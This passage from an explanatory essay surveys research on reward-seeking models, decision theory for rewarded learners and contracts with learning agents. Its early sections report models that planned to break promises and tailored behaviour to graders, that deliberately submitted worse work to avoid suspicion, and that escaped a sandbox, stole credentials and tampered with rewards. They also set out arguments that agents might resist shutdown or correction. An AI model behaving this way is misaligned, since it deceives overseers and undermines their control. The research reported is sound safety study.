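For the coding styles, Højmark and colleagues used log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a probability $p$, because percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. On this scale, the late version was more than five times as sensitive to the grader as the early one. In one example, the late version recalled that the leadership demanded honesty, noted that its grader ran unit tests, and made the promise while planning to break it.

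The late version already broke the promise about as often before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, which means its honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn reward.

Reading a model's reasoning would miss some reward-seeking. On tests designed to reveal it, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. The evidence from Claude Fable 5 is stronger, because suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered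 its reward in training.

The study does not settle why the late version followed its grader. It might have treated approval as an end in itself or as a way to protect some other goal from being trained away, and the measurement can't distinguish these. The study also doesn't measure how much the later safety training would have changed this behavior. The researchers considered several other explanations for the trend, such as later versions absorbing the documents better, and found that none accounted for it, but all four versions came from the same training run.

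Reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The model did not become more reward-seeking. Perhaps its reinforcement learning was too short or too mild, or the method works less well on it. Vigji trained small add-on sets of weights, whereas the original researchers retrained all of o3's weights. This difference probably isn't the reason, because the original researchers used the same kind of add-on with gpt-oss-120b and found large effects.

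### What happens when training rewards cheating

One might expect models that learn to cheat on tests to follow their graders more closely. Two models that the research organisation Redwood Research trained to reward-hack, independently of the o3 study, fit this pattern. Højmark and colleagues measured how much more often each model used a coding style when the grader preferred it and another party did not. The gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Redwood judged that Kimi had learned the cheating less thoroughly.

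A model can also cheat without thinking about reward. It might have learned only to mark difficult tests so that the computer skips them. That habit earns reward, but the model would keep it even after learning that its grader had started to penalise skipped tests, whereas a reward-seeker would stop.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI*, reports that Anthropic trained a much larger model on many of its real training environments where cheating could earn reward, to show what might plausibly have happened without its usual precautions. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox (a closed-off test environment), stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function.

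Training on exploitable tasks seems to have changed more than one of the model's goals. Seeking reward would explain why it stole an answer key, but not why it gave advice on building biological weapons when a researcher asked, since that earned it no obvious reward. The experiment doesn't show how much cheating a training run must reward before such changes appear.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

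Varied training corrected the CoinRun agent's behavior, because running right no longer earned the reward when the coin was elsewhere. But varied training may also encourage reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, compares two ways for a language model to earn reward. The language model can learn a separate skill for each environment, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and use that skill in every environment.

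To see why the variety of environments matters, suppose a local skill takes 100 practice runs in its own environment, and the general habit takes 1,000 runs in any mixture of environments. With 5 environments, the model can learn every local skill in 500 runs, before it learns the general habit. With 100 environments, the local skills need 10,000 runs, but the habit still needs only 1,000. If training stops after 5,000 runs, the model has learned the habit but none of the local skills, which have had only 50 runs each.

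*Physics of RL* models both reward-seeking and local skills as improving when training uses them. More environments then favour reward-seeking if it starts out more skilled on average and if improvements in it transfer between environments at least as well as improvements in local skills do. Even if reward-seeking is very rare at first, it can take over when the environments are varied enough. The number of environments needed rises with the starting rarity, in nearly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. For example, if making reward-seeking ten times rarer doubled the number of environments needed, making it a hundred times rarer would about quadruple it.

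The author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic, including that practice with one approach does not improve the other. One commenter on the post objects that skills take resources, so a model gains little from learning both if working out what the grader wants only helps once it has learned the local skill. Another points out that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking.

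*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across environments. These include reward-seeking, but also reading the user's instructions carefully and following them.

Whether training favors following instructions or seeking reward may depend on how often graders are wrong. If graders reward the wrong thing in 2 environments out of 100, a model that follows the instructions earns full reward in 98 of them, while one that correctly guesses what the grader wants earns it in all 100. With perfect graders, both earn the same, and the result depends on which strategy is easier to learn. The framework allows such comparisons, but someone still has to measure how well each strategy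 transfers in the large training runs that matter most. Apollo's tests across several training methods support the framework's accounting but don't show that reward-seeking has the advantage.

### Motives close to reward-seeking

A reward-seeker in the usual sense wants a high reward on its current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds such a model plausible should also take similar motivations seriously, since training could favour them too and they carry different risks. For example, a model might aim to be the version its developer keeps. It would behave like a reward-seeker on most tasks but give up reward when a high score seemed likely to get it replaced.

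Højmark and colleagues cite a somewhat similar case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. A model gained access to the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious.

This bears on Hubinger and colleagues' conditions for deceptive alignment. The model's reasoning at least sometimes took into account that training would change its successors. The evidence does not show that the model had a goal its developers would reject, or that it was waiting for training to end. Occasional reasoning of this sort also doesn't establish how much of the model's behaviour depends on it, because stated reasoning and action were only loosely connected in the o3 tests.

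### Can users steer an agent that learns from experience?

David Silver and Richard Sutton are much more hopeful about learned goals. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they propose that AI agents learn less from human text and more from long streams of their own experience. The agents' rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they come from measurable effects in the world instead of a person's opinion of a planned action. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken.

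The user would steer this reward by reporting how satisfied they are. These reports would train a neural network to combine the measurements better, and the agent would learn from the combined reward, so a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning. Silver and Sutton argue that people could gradually correct a bad reward, as they change the targets they set for each other when someone games those targets, but accept that this does not guarantee perfect alignment.

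Steven Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), argues that a sufficiently capable agent with the fitness reward might force its user to exercise, and would have a reason to stop the user from switching it off. Making user satisfaction the higher goal doesn't remove the problem, because an agent can raise satisfaction by deceiving or pressuring the user. The agent would also have a reason to prevent changes to its reward that would make its present plans score worse. Gradual correction works only while people can still see what is wrong and act on it.

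Relying on the user's satisfaction can cause problems even in a modest case. Suppose the user rates a week of hard exercise 7 out of 10, and an easy week with a flattering progress report 8. The steering network then learns to put less weight on steps, and the agent learns to flatter. The learning process is riggable, just as it was for the child who chose which parent to ask about a career.

The late version of o3 gives Silver and Sutton some support. When it learned that its grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise 9% of the time instead of 87%, so changing what a model expects to earn reward can greatly change its behaviour. An agent that keeps learning will also tend to stop pursuing things that were only correlated with reward. If the depot's network were still training, it would stop using the flooded main road once deliveries there no longer earned reward.

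The same result supports Byrnes's worry about correction. A user who corrected the late version might see honest behaviour and conclude the problem was solved, when the model had only learned what was being rewarded. If the user later stopped checking, or if a flattering report earned just as much reward, the model might stop being honest. Olmo 3 is a reason not to assume that every agent trained by reward ends up this way.

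The 2026 studies are less relevant to the forced exercise. A reader's comment on *Physics of RL* uses the fitness reward to distinguish an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal from one that leaves the signal alone and threatens to kill the user unless they exercise. The coercive agent need not think about its grader. It only has to plan well for the reward it received, so a proof that models never become reward-seekers would not make it safe. The fault is in the reward, as it was with the depot's scan log.

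There is little evidence on whether an agent would resist correction. The Anthropic model was willing to tamper with its reward, but the company had set out to make a model that cheats. That model and the o3 versions learned from their developers' training tasks, not over months from a user's health data. A closer test of the proposal would be to train an agent on a grounded reward that its user can revise, give it the means to delay or discourage a revision, and see whether it uses them.

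## Which decision theory does a rewarded learner follow?

Even if training succeeds and the agent pursues exactly what the principal values, it needs a way to calculate the expected utility of each action. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply one, because it ranks lotteries without determining which lottery an action amounts to. The answer is obvious in most decisions, but it is disputed when someone has predicted what the agent will do and has already acted on the prediction.

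### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, named after the physicist William Newcomb, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time and utility equals money.

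Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given the action. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, works out the two values:

$$\text{one box: } 0.9 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 900{,}000$$

$$\text{both boxes: } 0.9 \times 1{,}000 + 0.1 \times 1{,}001{,}000 = 101{,}000$$

Under causal decision theory, an action is judged only by what it causes, and the choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. If the box contains the million with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $1{,}000{,}000q$ for taking only that box and $1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$ for taking both, so taking both is better by \$1,000 whatever $q$ is.

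Evidential and causal decision theory both tell the agent to maximise expected utility. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, they differ over whether the states of the world must be probabilistically or causally independent of the agent's acts. So in Newcomb's problem, two agents with the same utility function and the same beliefs about the predictor can make opposite choices. The predictor only has to be slightly better than chance, since taking one box has the higher evidential value at any accuracy above 50.05%.

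Philosophers have not settled the matter. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes both theories as particularly influential and notes that they tend to disagree in "exotic" problems, which typically involve a highly accurate predictor. Such problems may be less exotic for software. Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that Newcomb's problem is easy to set up for an agent whose source code can be copied, because the predictor can run the copy.

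Choosing evidential decision theory may not determine the agent's behaviour either. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem relied on the agent's inclinations, and the agent discovers these by thinking the problem through. Its final choice then tells it nothing more about the contents of the opaque box, so even an evidential reasoner expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. Brian Skyrms showed that this kind of deliberation can instead get stuck in indecision. Huttegger replies with a model in which the agent expects the link between its choice and the box's contents to have vanished by the time it finishes deliberating, and this agent takes both boxes. Huttegger accepts that evidential and causal decision theory can still conflict when an agent expects not to be fully effective.

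### When an overseer computes the reward

Paul Christiano proposed in 2014 that an agent could choose whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after long consideration, instead of pursuing a goal of its own. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the idea. Christiano saw one advantage in that an agent with a fixed goal might never correct a bad decision theory, whereas in an unforeseen case an approval-directed agent would do what its overseer approved of.

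Oesterheld asks when the overseer's decision theory really does prevail. The causal model has four parts:

1. Earlier events influence the agent's action, $A$. They include whatever the predictor relied on, so the action is evidence about the prediction.
2. The action influences some later events, but not the contents of the box.
3. The overseer sees the action and may also make an observation, $O$, of the world.
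4. The overseer then calculates the reward, $R$, as an estimate of the principal's utility, $U$.

The overseer also knows everything the agent knows, and may have extra information about how to calculate the reward, which the formulas here leave out.

The overseer can estimate utility evidentially, as $E[U \mid a, o]$, or causally, as $E[U \mid do(a), o]$. Judea Pearl's notation $do(a)$ means that something outside the model sets the action to $a$. This cuts the action's link with its causes, so the action no longer carries evidence about the prediction. The agent can likewise maximise either $E[R \mid a]$ or $E[R \mid do(a)]$.

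Suppose the overseer counts the money before giving the reward. Once the overseer has seen $1,000,000, its estimate doesn't depend on which action the agent took or on how the overseer treats that action, so both formulas give a reward of 1,000,000. The agent is therefore maximising the money itself, and its own decision theory determines its choice. An evidential agent compares expected payoffs of 900,000 and 101,000 and takes one box, while a causal agent takes both.

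Now suppose the money goes straight into a fund that the overseer can't inspect, so the reward has to depend on the action alone. An evidential overseer gives a reward of 900,000 for taking one box and 101,000 for taking both. A causal overseer who thinks there is a 50% chance that the million is there gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both. In either case, the agent's action causes the reward as well as being evidence for it, so evidential and causal agents both choose the action with the higher reward.

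The general proof follows the same lines. If the observation settles the estimate, then $E[U \mid a,o] = E[U \mid do(a),o] = E[U \mid o]$. The average of an estimate over all the evidence the overseer might see equals the estimate made without that evidence, which gives

$$E[R \mid a] = E[U \mid a], \qquad E[R \mid do(a)] = E[U \mid do(a)]$$

whichever formula the overseer used. If the reward depends only on the action, it is some function $f(a)$, and $E[R \mid a] = E[R \mid do(a)] = f(a)$ whichever formula the agent uses.

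| Overseer sees | Agent's theory | Choice with an evidential overseer | Choice with a causal overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money | Evidential | One box | One box |
| The money | Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Only the action | Evidential | One box | Both boxes |
| Only the action | Causal | One box | Both boxes |

A causal overseer who sees only the action must either reward the agent using a less accurate estimate or accept what they regard as the wrong choice. Causal theorists agree that once the agent has taken one box, the best estimate of what it got is 900,000. They deny only that this number should guide the choice, but the agent will use whatever number the overseer gives it as a reward.

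Most real overseers will see something in between. Suppose a causal agent has an evidential overseer who inspects the money with probability $s$ and otherwise sees only the action. By taking both boxes, the agent gains $1,000 if the overseer inspects the money and loses 799,000 in reward if not, so it takes one box unless $s$ is above 99.875%. If the theories are swapped, an evidential agent takes one box when its causal overseer inspects the money more than one time in 800. In this problem, occasional use of the evidential formula by either party is enough to produce one-boxing, because the evidential stakes are so much larger.

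Oesterheld concludes that a principal who wants the overseer to settle such questions must have the reward assigned before the overseer observes anything new about the world. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), which turns an idea much like Christiano's into a training method, gives similar advice. It trains agents to maximise only their immediate reward, which includes an overseer's forecast of how useful each step will be. The forecast must not depend on the step's observed consequences, because the agent could then learn to manipulate those consequences. In one test, the agent was a language model that rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. When the overseer's approval came from having a frozen model make the decision and scoring the result, the agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of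 the rewritten text.

This is a drawback for any principal who delegates because the agent can find out more than the principal can. The depot's program learned which route worked by seeing whether parcels arrived. A manager who rated each route before the van left would already have to know which one worked. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) describes the same difficulty for AI that runs scientific experiments. Rewarding statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, but rewarding only correct procedure may restrict the agent too much for it to discover anything.

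Oesterheld's result covers a single decision, which can be the choice of a whole policy, by an agent that has already formed a model of the world and is known to follow one of the two theories. The result leaves open which theory, if any, describes a program that starts with empty averages and learns by trial and error.

### Learning when others know the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a self-driving car to introduce environments in which the results depend on the agent's policy as well as on its action. The car drives carefully on some days and assertively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which sort of day it is, and the careful days have fewer accidents and only slightly longer journeys, so the company makes every car careful. Drivers soon learn that these cars always give way and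 start cutting in front of them, which makes journeys much longer than the trial suggested. The paper cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars in this way.

Their version of Newcomb's problem has a predictor who knows the agent's policy but not how a random choice will turn out. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the predictor fills the opaque box with probability $p$. A full opaque box is worth 10 and the transparent box is worth 5. The averages under three policies are:

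| Probability of taking one box | Average from one box | Average from both boxes | Average over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 9.75 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.25 |

Under every policy, a learner that tries both actions will correctly find that taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. Yet the learner earns the most overall under the policy that takes one box most often. The learner compares actions while holding the policy fixed, so the comparison leaves out the policy's effect on the predictor.

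Bell and colleagues connect this with ratifiability, an idea from decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it ever takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Here, always taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy. They prove that a learner which assigns values to actions can converge only to a ratifiable policy. The proof assumes that the learner ends up almost always taking the action with the highest estimate, and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges. If the learner converged to a policy that kept taking an inferior action, its estimates would eventually rank that action below another, and it would move away from that policy.

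Accurate estimates normally require continued exploration. Without it, a learner can settle on any policy that always takes the same action. The depot program that stopped exploring got stuck on the worse route. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that stops exploring can settle on one-boxing, the best policy, because it never finds out that taking both boxes would pay more.

### A problem where the learner never settles

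A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the effects of actions change continuously with the policy, but the learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues study Death in Damascus, a problem in which a traveller chooses between two cities and Death has already gone to the one the traveller was predicted to choose. For a version that the learner can repeat, suppose that a thief robs vans on the depot's two routes. The thief knows how often the van takes each route and waits on each route as often as the van takes it. A trip is worth 10 if the van gets through and 0 if it meets the thief.

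Let $a$ be the probability that the van takes route A. Route A is then worth $10(1-a)$ and route B is worth $10a$. They are equal only at $a = 0.5$, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also the best policy, worth 5 on average.

The depot's ε-greedy program can't choose the two routes with equal probability, because it always gives more weight to the one with the higher average. With ε at 0.1, it takes that route on 95% of trips. While that route is A, trips on A earn 0.5 on average and the occasional trips on B earn 9.5. Eventually B's average overtakes A's and the program switches, but the thief switches too. The van gets through on only 9.5% of trips, and more experience doesn't raise that rate.

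Another common learner, called softmax, applies the Boltzmann rule described earlier to its own estimates, with a "temperature" ($1/\beta$) that falls over time. It can mix routes in any proportion if their estimates are close. Suppose a robbery on route B loses only half the value of the trip. If the van takes B with probability $b$, route B is worth $10 - 5b$ and route A is worth $10b$. These are equal when $b = 2/3$, which is again the best policy and the only ratifiable one. In simulations of the equivalent problem, Bell and colleagues found that softmax learners reliably reached these proportions if the temperature fell slowly enough.

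Softmax learners don't always settle on a ratifiable policy, though. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, but a learner's own experience pushes it away when it gets close to that policy. They prove that softmax learners with a slowly falling temperature almost surely never settle on it.

### Does repeating what worked lead to one box?

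*Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that high rewards have followed in the past. Such an agent behaves as evidential decision theory recommends. If the predictor predicts 90% of the agent's choices correctly, taking one box will have earned the agent about $900,000 on average and taking both about $101,000, so the agent will take one box.

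This does not conflict with the ratifiability result, because the two results assume different predictors. Oesterheld's conclusion holds for a predictor that foresees the learner's every action, including its experiments. As Bell and colleagues note, that makes the problem an ordinary one for reinforcement learning, because the reward depends only on the action. Their own predictor knows how often the agent experiments but not when. A learner that usually takes one box will therefore usually find the million there when it tries taking both.

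The argument for evidential behaviour thus requires a series of similar problems, rewards that reflect the actual payoff, and a learner that keeps records for the same thing the predictor predicts. If the predictor responds to policies, the learner has to keep an average for each policy. A learner that compared the entries in the last column of the table above would take one box as often as it could.

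Even a learner that keeps averages for actions can take one box most of the time, because its averages mix results from different policies. Suppose an ε-greedy program has favoured one box so far, with an average of 9.5, and its first trial of both boxes pays 15. It switches to favouring both boxes, but the predictor now expects this, so the next two trials will probably pay 5 each. The average for both boxes then falls to $25/3 \approx 8.3$, and the program goes back to one box. If this pattern continues with ε at 0.1, the program favours one box about 94% of the time and averages nearly 9.5. A program that began by favouring both boxes could stay there and average 5.25. The theorem doesn't rule out the first program's higher average, because it covers only policies that settle down and that program's policy never does.

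### Learning the value of a whole policy

Several later papers evaluate policies instead of actions. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built an agent that rates each policy by its expected reward under the worst hypothesis it considers possible. They tested it on Newcomb's problem with $10 in the opaque box, $1 in the transparent one and a predictor of accuracy $\alpha$. A policy that takes one box with probability $p$ earns

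$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha - 1) + 1 - \alpha\,] + (1 - p)$$

This rises with $p$ when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The test shows that rating whole policies gives the best result once the agent knows how the predictor responds.

Research on performative reinforcement learning addresses how to find out how others respond when deploying a policy changes the environment. A common approach is to deploy a policy, learn the best reply to the resulting environment, deploy that, and repeat. This can converge to a "performatively stable" policy, one that is optimal in the environment it produces. Stability is very close to ratifiability and has the same defect in Newcomb's problem, where always taking both boxes is stable even though it earns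 5 and always taking one box earns 10.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy that does best once the environment has reacted to it. Their algorithm tries slightly different policies, measures how well each does in the environment it produces, and moves in the direction that increases the total of the reward and a bonus for varied choices. They prove that it reaches the highest total in a reasonable amount of computation if the environment reacts smoothly and the bonus is large compared with the reaction. Because the total includes the bonus, the policy they find may not be the one that earns the most reward, especially where the environment reacts strongly.

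Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, drops the smoothness assumption and lets the agent draw a policy at random from a mixture before each episode. A learning rule then always reaches a mixture that no small change would improve if the environments stayed the same. The same cannot always be achieved for larger changes, and Mandal gives an example in which every mixture falls short by a fixed amount. Both conditions are forms of stability, so even meeting them perfectly would not lead the agent to take one box.

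### What the principal must specify besides utility

The car company could have a perfect utility function for safety and journey times and still deploy the wrong policy if its trials make the wrong comparison. Assigning careful and assertive driving to days at random shows which style works better given what other drivers currently expect. To compare policies, the company must run each one until other drivers have got used to it, which might take months. If the car can choose between two styles in each of ten situations, it has 1,024 policies to compare even without random choices, so the company will need some model of how drivers react.

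When an agent has an overseer, the principal has to decide when the overseer gives the reward and how the overseer estimates utility. If the overseer sees some of the results before giving the reward, the principal must also choose the agent's decision theory. Oesterheld recommends aligning the agent's and the overseer's decision theories in such cases.

The principal's own decision theory may be the wrong one to install. Oesterheld notes that evidential and causal decision theory can each recommend changing to a slightly different theory. Suppose a principal who accepts causal theory is programming an agent that will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor will examine the program tomorrow. Today's programming will affect the prediction, so by the principal's causal reasoning, an agent that takes one box is worth $900,000 and an agent that takes both is worth $101,000. If the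 predictor examined the program yesterday and will not look again, the principal should install an agent that takes both.

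## What happens when the learner or another principal has different interests?

When the depot ran its own routing program, the manager could set the program's goal. Suppose the depot now hires a courier firm whose program chooses routes to make money for the firm. The manager can influence that program only by paying for results. Interests can also conflict when a rival depot has its own learning program, or when two owners share one program and disagree about what it should do.

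### Paying a learner for results

Suppose a delivery is worth £12 to the depot. The firm's program can take route A, which delivers 60% of parcels and costs the firm £2 a trip, or route B, which delivers 40% and costs £1. It can also turn the trip down. Route A costs £1 more and raises the delivery rate by 20 percentage points, so the firm, like the human driver who earned a bonus, prefers A only if the depot pays more than £5 per delivery. At exactly £5, the firm earns £1 a trip on either route.

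A principal who announces a contract in advance, to an agent who understands it and resolves ties in the principal's favour, can get at most the commitment payoff, $U^*$. Here it is $0.6 \times (12 - 5) = £4.20$ a trip. (The best contract for route B pays £2.50 and leaves the depot £3.80.)

A learner doesn't work out the best reply to a contract. It finds out by trial which route pays. Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, ask how much a principal can still secure. They assume only that the agent is a no-regret learner, which means that its total regret over $T$ rounds, $\text{Reg}(T)$, grows more slowly than $T$. They prove that the principal can get an average of at least

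$$U^* - O\!\left(\sqrt{\text{Reg}(T)/T}\right)$$

where $O$ stands for "at most a constant times". If $\text{Reg}(T) = \sqrt{T}$ and there are 10,000 trips, the average regret is 0.01 and its square root is 0.1. The shortfall is therefore of order 0.1, multiplied by a constant that depends on the stakes.

The courier firm shows where the square root comes from. At a bonus of exactly £5, a program could take route B every day without any regret, which would leave the depot only £2.80. The manager has to pay a little more to make mistakes costly to the firm. With an average regret of £0.01 a trip, the worst cases are:

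| Bonus | Firm's gain from choosing A over B | Largest possible share of trips on B | Depot's guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5.10 | £0.02 | 50% | £3.45 |
| £5.50 | £0.10 | 10% | £3.77 |
| £6.00 | £0.20 | 5% | £3.54 |

A small increase allows many mistakes, and a large one is expensive on every trip. The best compromise is a bonus of about £5.34, which guarantees £3.80. With a hundred times as many trips, the shortfall would shrink by only about two-thirds. The manager needs to know how much regret the program may have, but not how it learns, and can keep the same contract throughout. Lin and Chen show that in some problems no strategy guarantees a shortfall of a smaller order.

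### Exploiting a learner, and how to prevent it

A manager who changes the contract partway through can sometimes get more than $U^*$. Suppose the firm's program keeps a running total of what each option would have earned and chooses the option with the highest total. The manager pays slightly more than £5 per delivery for 5,000 trips, then nothing for the next 5,000.

| Option | Total after 5,000 trips | Total after 10,000 trips |
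|---|---|---|
| Route A | just over £5,000 | about −£5,000 |
| Route B | about £5,000 | about £0 |
| Turn trips down | £0 | £0 |

The program takes route A as long as the bonus lasts. When the bonus stops, A's total falls by £2 a trip and B's by £1, so the program switches to B. It keeps driving without pay until B's total reaches zero, which takes the remaining 5,000 trips. The depot keeps £4.20 a trip in the first half and £4.80 in the second, an average of £4.50.

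The firm earns £5,000 and then loses it again, yet its regret is practically zero, because no single option would have earned more over the whole period. Regret compares the program with one fixed choice, and the mistake here was to drive B in the second half when it could have stayed at home. Swap regret detects this kind of mistake. It is the most the learner could have gained by a rule of the form "every time you took this action, take that one instead":

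$$\text{SReg}(T) = \max_{d} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[v_t(d(a_t)) - v_t(a_t)\big]$$

Here $v_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would earn the agent in round $t$, and $d$ assigns a replacement to each action. Replacing B with "turn the trip down" would have saved the firm £5,000, so its average swap regret is £0.50 a trip.

Against a learner with low swap regret, the principal can't average more than $U^* + O(\text{SReg}(T)/T)$, even by changing the contract as often as it likes. Lin and Chen explain that such a learner is always close to its best reply, given what it was doing at the time. Several standard methods don't guarantee low swap regret, including multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of actions that would have earned more so far. Lin and Chen prove that a principal can do much better than $U^*$ against such learners in a persuasion problem, where the principal influences the agent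 by choosing what information to reveal instead of paying it.

If the firm knew something about its own costs that the depot didn't, the depot could sometimes gain much more than the cap of $U^*$, even from a learner with no swap regret.

An agent that never corrects its beliefs is even easier to exploit. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* simulated agents with wrong beliefs about the environment. They were promised more than agents with correct beliefs but received less, and the principal benefited. For example, suppose the firm thinks that 20% of parcels on route A and none on route B arrive before nine in the morning. The true figure for A is 5%. The depot replaces its £5 bonus with £10 for each parcel that arrives before nine. The firm expects £2 a trip on A, just enough to cover the cost, so it takes that route. The depot has doubled the promised bonus but pays an average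 of £0.50 a trip instead of £3.

To write such contracts, the principal has to know what the agent believes. In the same simulations, the principal learned this from the agent's choices, starting with 300 candidate sets of beliefs. It reliably identified the right set when each round had three decisions, but sometimes settled on the wrong one when each round had only one. Even small differences between candidates could hurt the principal, because they could change how the agent responded to a contract.

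### Contracts for tasks with many steps

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) extends contracts to tasks in which each result affects what is possible next. The principal observes the situation and the result of each step, but not the agent's action, and can't take payments from the agent.

In one step of an example from Ivanov and colleagues, the agent can make an effort that costs 0.8 and succeeds 90% of the time, or make no effort and succeed 10% of the time. Success is worth 14/9, about 1.56, to the principal. A payment of 1 for success is just enough to make the effort worthwhile, and the principal keeps 0.5 on average. If the payment is 0.99, the agent makes no effort and the principal's average drops to 0.06. Ivanov and colleagues therefore consider small extra payments, which they call nudging, to guard against errors in the principal's estimates.

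Now suppose the task has two such steps. The principal could threaten to pay nothing in the second step if the first one fails. The agent would then have more to lose by failing, so a payment of 0.9 would be enough in the first step, and the principal's expected total would rise from 1 to about 1.06. But once the first step had failed, carrying out the threat would leave the principal about 0.34 worse off, so an agent that expects the principal to act in its own interest at that point won't believe the threat.

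Ivanov and colleagues look for contracts that don't rely on empty threats. Game theorists call the result a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each side's policy is best from every point onward. The method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the principal's future contracts fixed, and find the agent's best response to any offer.
2. Hold those responses fixed, and find the best contract for the principal in each situation.

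In a task with $T$ steps, this reaches the equilibrium after at most $T+1$ repetitions, because the last step is settled first and each repetition settles at least one earlier step.

When both sides had to learn by trial and error in randomly generated tasks, the principal's contracts came within 1–2% of the best possible result. Ivanov and colleagues then tried the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins on a grid. A coin of the player's own colour is worth 1 and any other coin 0.2, so the players would earn more in total if each left the other's coins alone, but selfish learners take them anyway. The principal learned to pay the players just over 30% of their combined earnings, and they did as well as fully cooperative players. Paying the same total as a flat percentage bonus on all earnings worked much less well, because the bonus was too large in some situations and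 too small in others.

*Principal-Agent Reward Shaping in MDPs* (Ben-Porat, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) proves that finding the best way to spend a limited budget is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper also gives fast approximate methods for two common kinds of task. In one small example, the agent's favourite path is worth 8 to the agent and 2 to the principal. Another path is worth 7 and 3.5, and a third is worth 6 and 5. With a budget of 1, the principal can add enough reward to get the agent to take the second path, but the third would require a budget of 2.

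### Contracts with language-model agents

A customer who pays an AI service by the token, the unit of text in which providers usually bill, can't see whether the extra text was needed. The provider may have a reason to make the model write more than the task requires, or to substitute a cheaper model. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that instead pays the agent a share $\alpha$ of the value of the result. The agent privately chooses a model and a number of tokens, $x$. Accuracy rises with $x$ but levels off:

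$$q(x) = M\,(1 - e^{-kx})$$

where $M$ is the highest accuracy the model can reach and $k$ is how quickly it gets there. (They also allow for a number of tokens that a model spends before it produces any correct answers.) The agent earns $\alpha q(x)$ less the cost of the tokens.

Their figures compare two small open models, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. The larger model can reach an accuracy of 82%, compared with 50% for the smaller one, but costs four times as much per token. The agent should switch to the larger model when its share reaches about 37%. If the principal wants only the smaller model, the best share to offer is about 14%, which gives an accuracy of 43% and leaves the principal with the equivalent of 37 percentage points of accuracy. A share of 37% gives an accuracy of about 70%, and the principal keeps 45 points. At 36%, the agent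 stays with the smaller model and the principal keeps only 30 points.

In the experiments, a program that learned by trial and error switched models at a share of 41%. For most of the other pairs of models, the switch also came within 10–15% of the predicted threshold. A principal that learned by trial and error against the trained agent ended up close to the predicted best share. These tests used questions with checkable answers, and the researchers set the token prices themselves, in most cases so that a switch would occur. The results therefore support the theory of how a learner responds to a share, but not any particular share for a commercial service.

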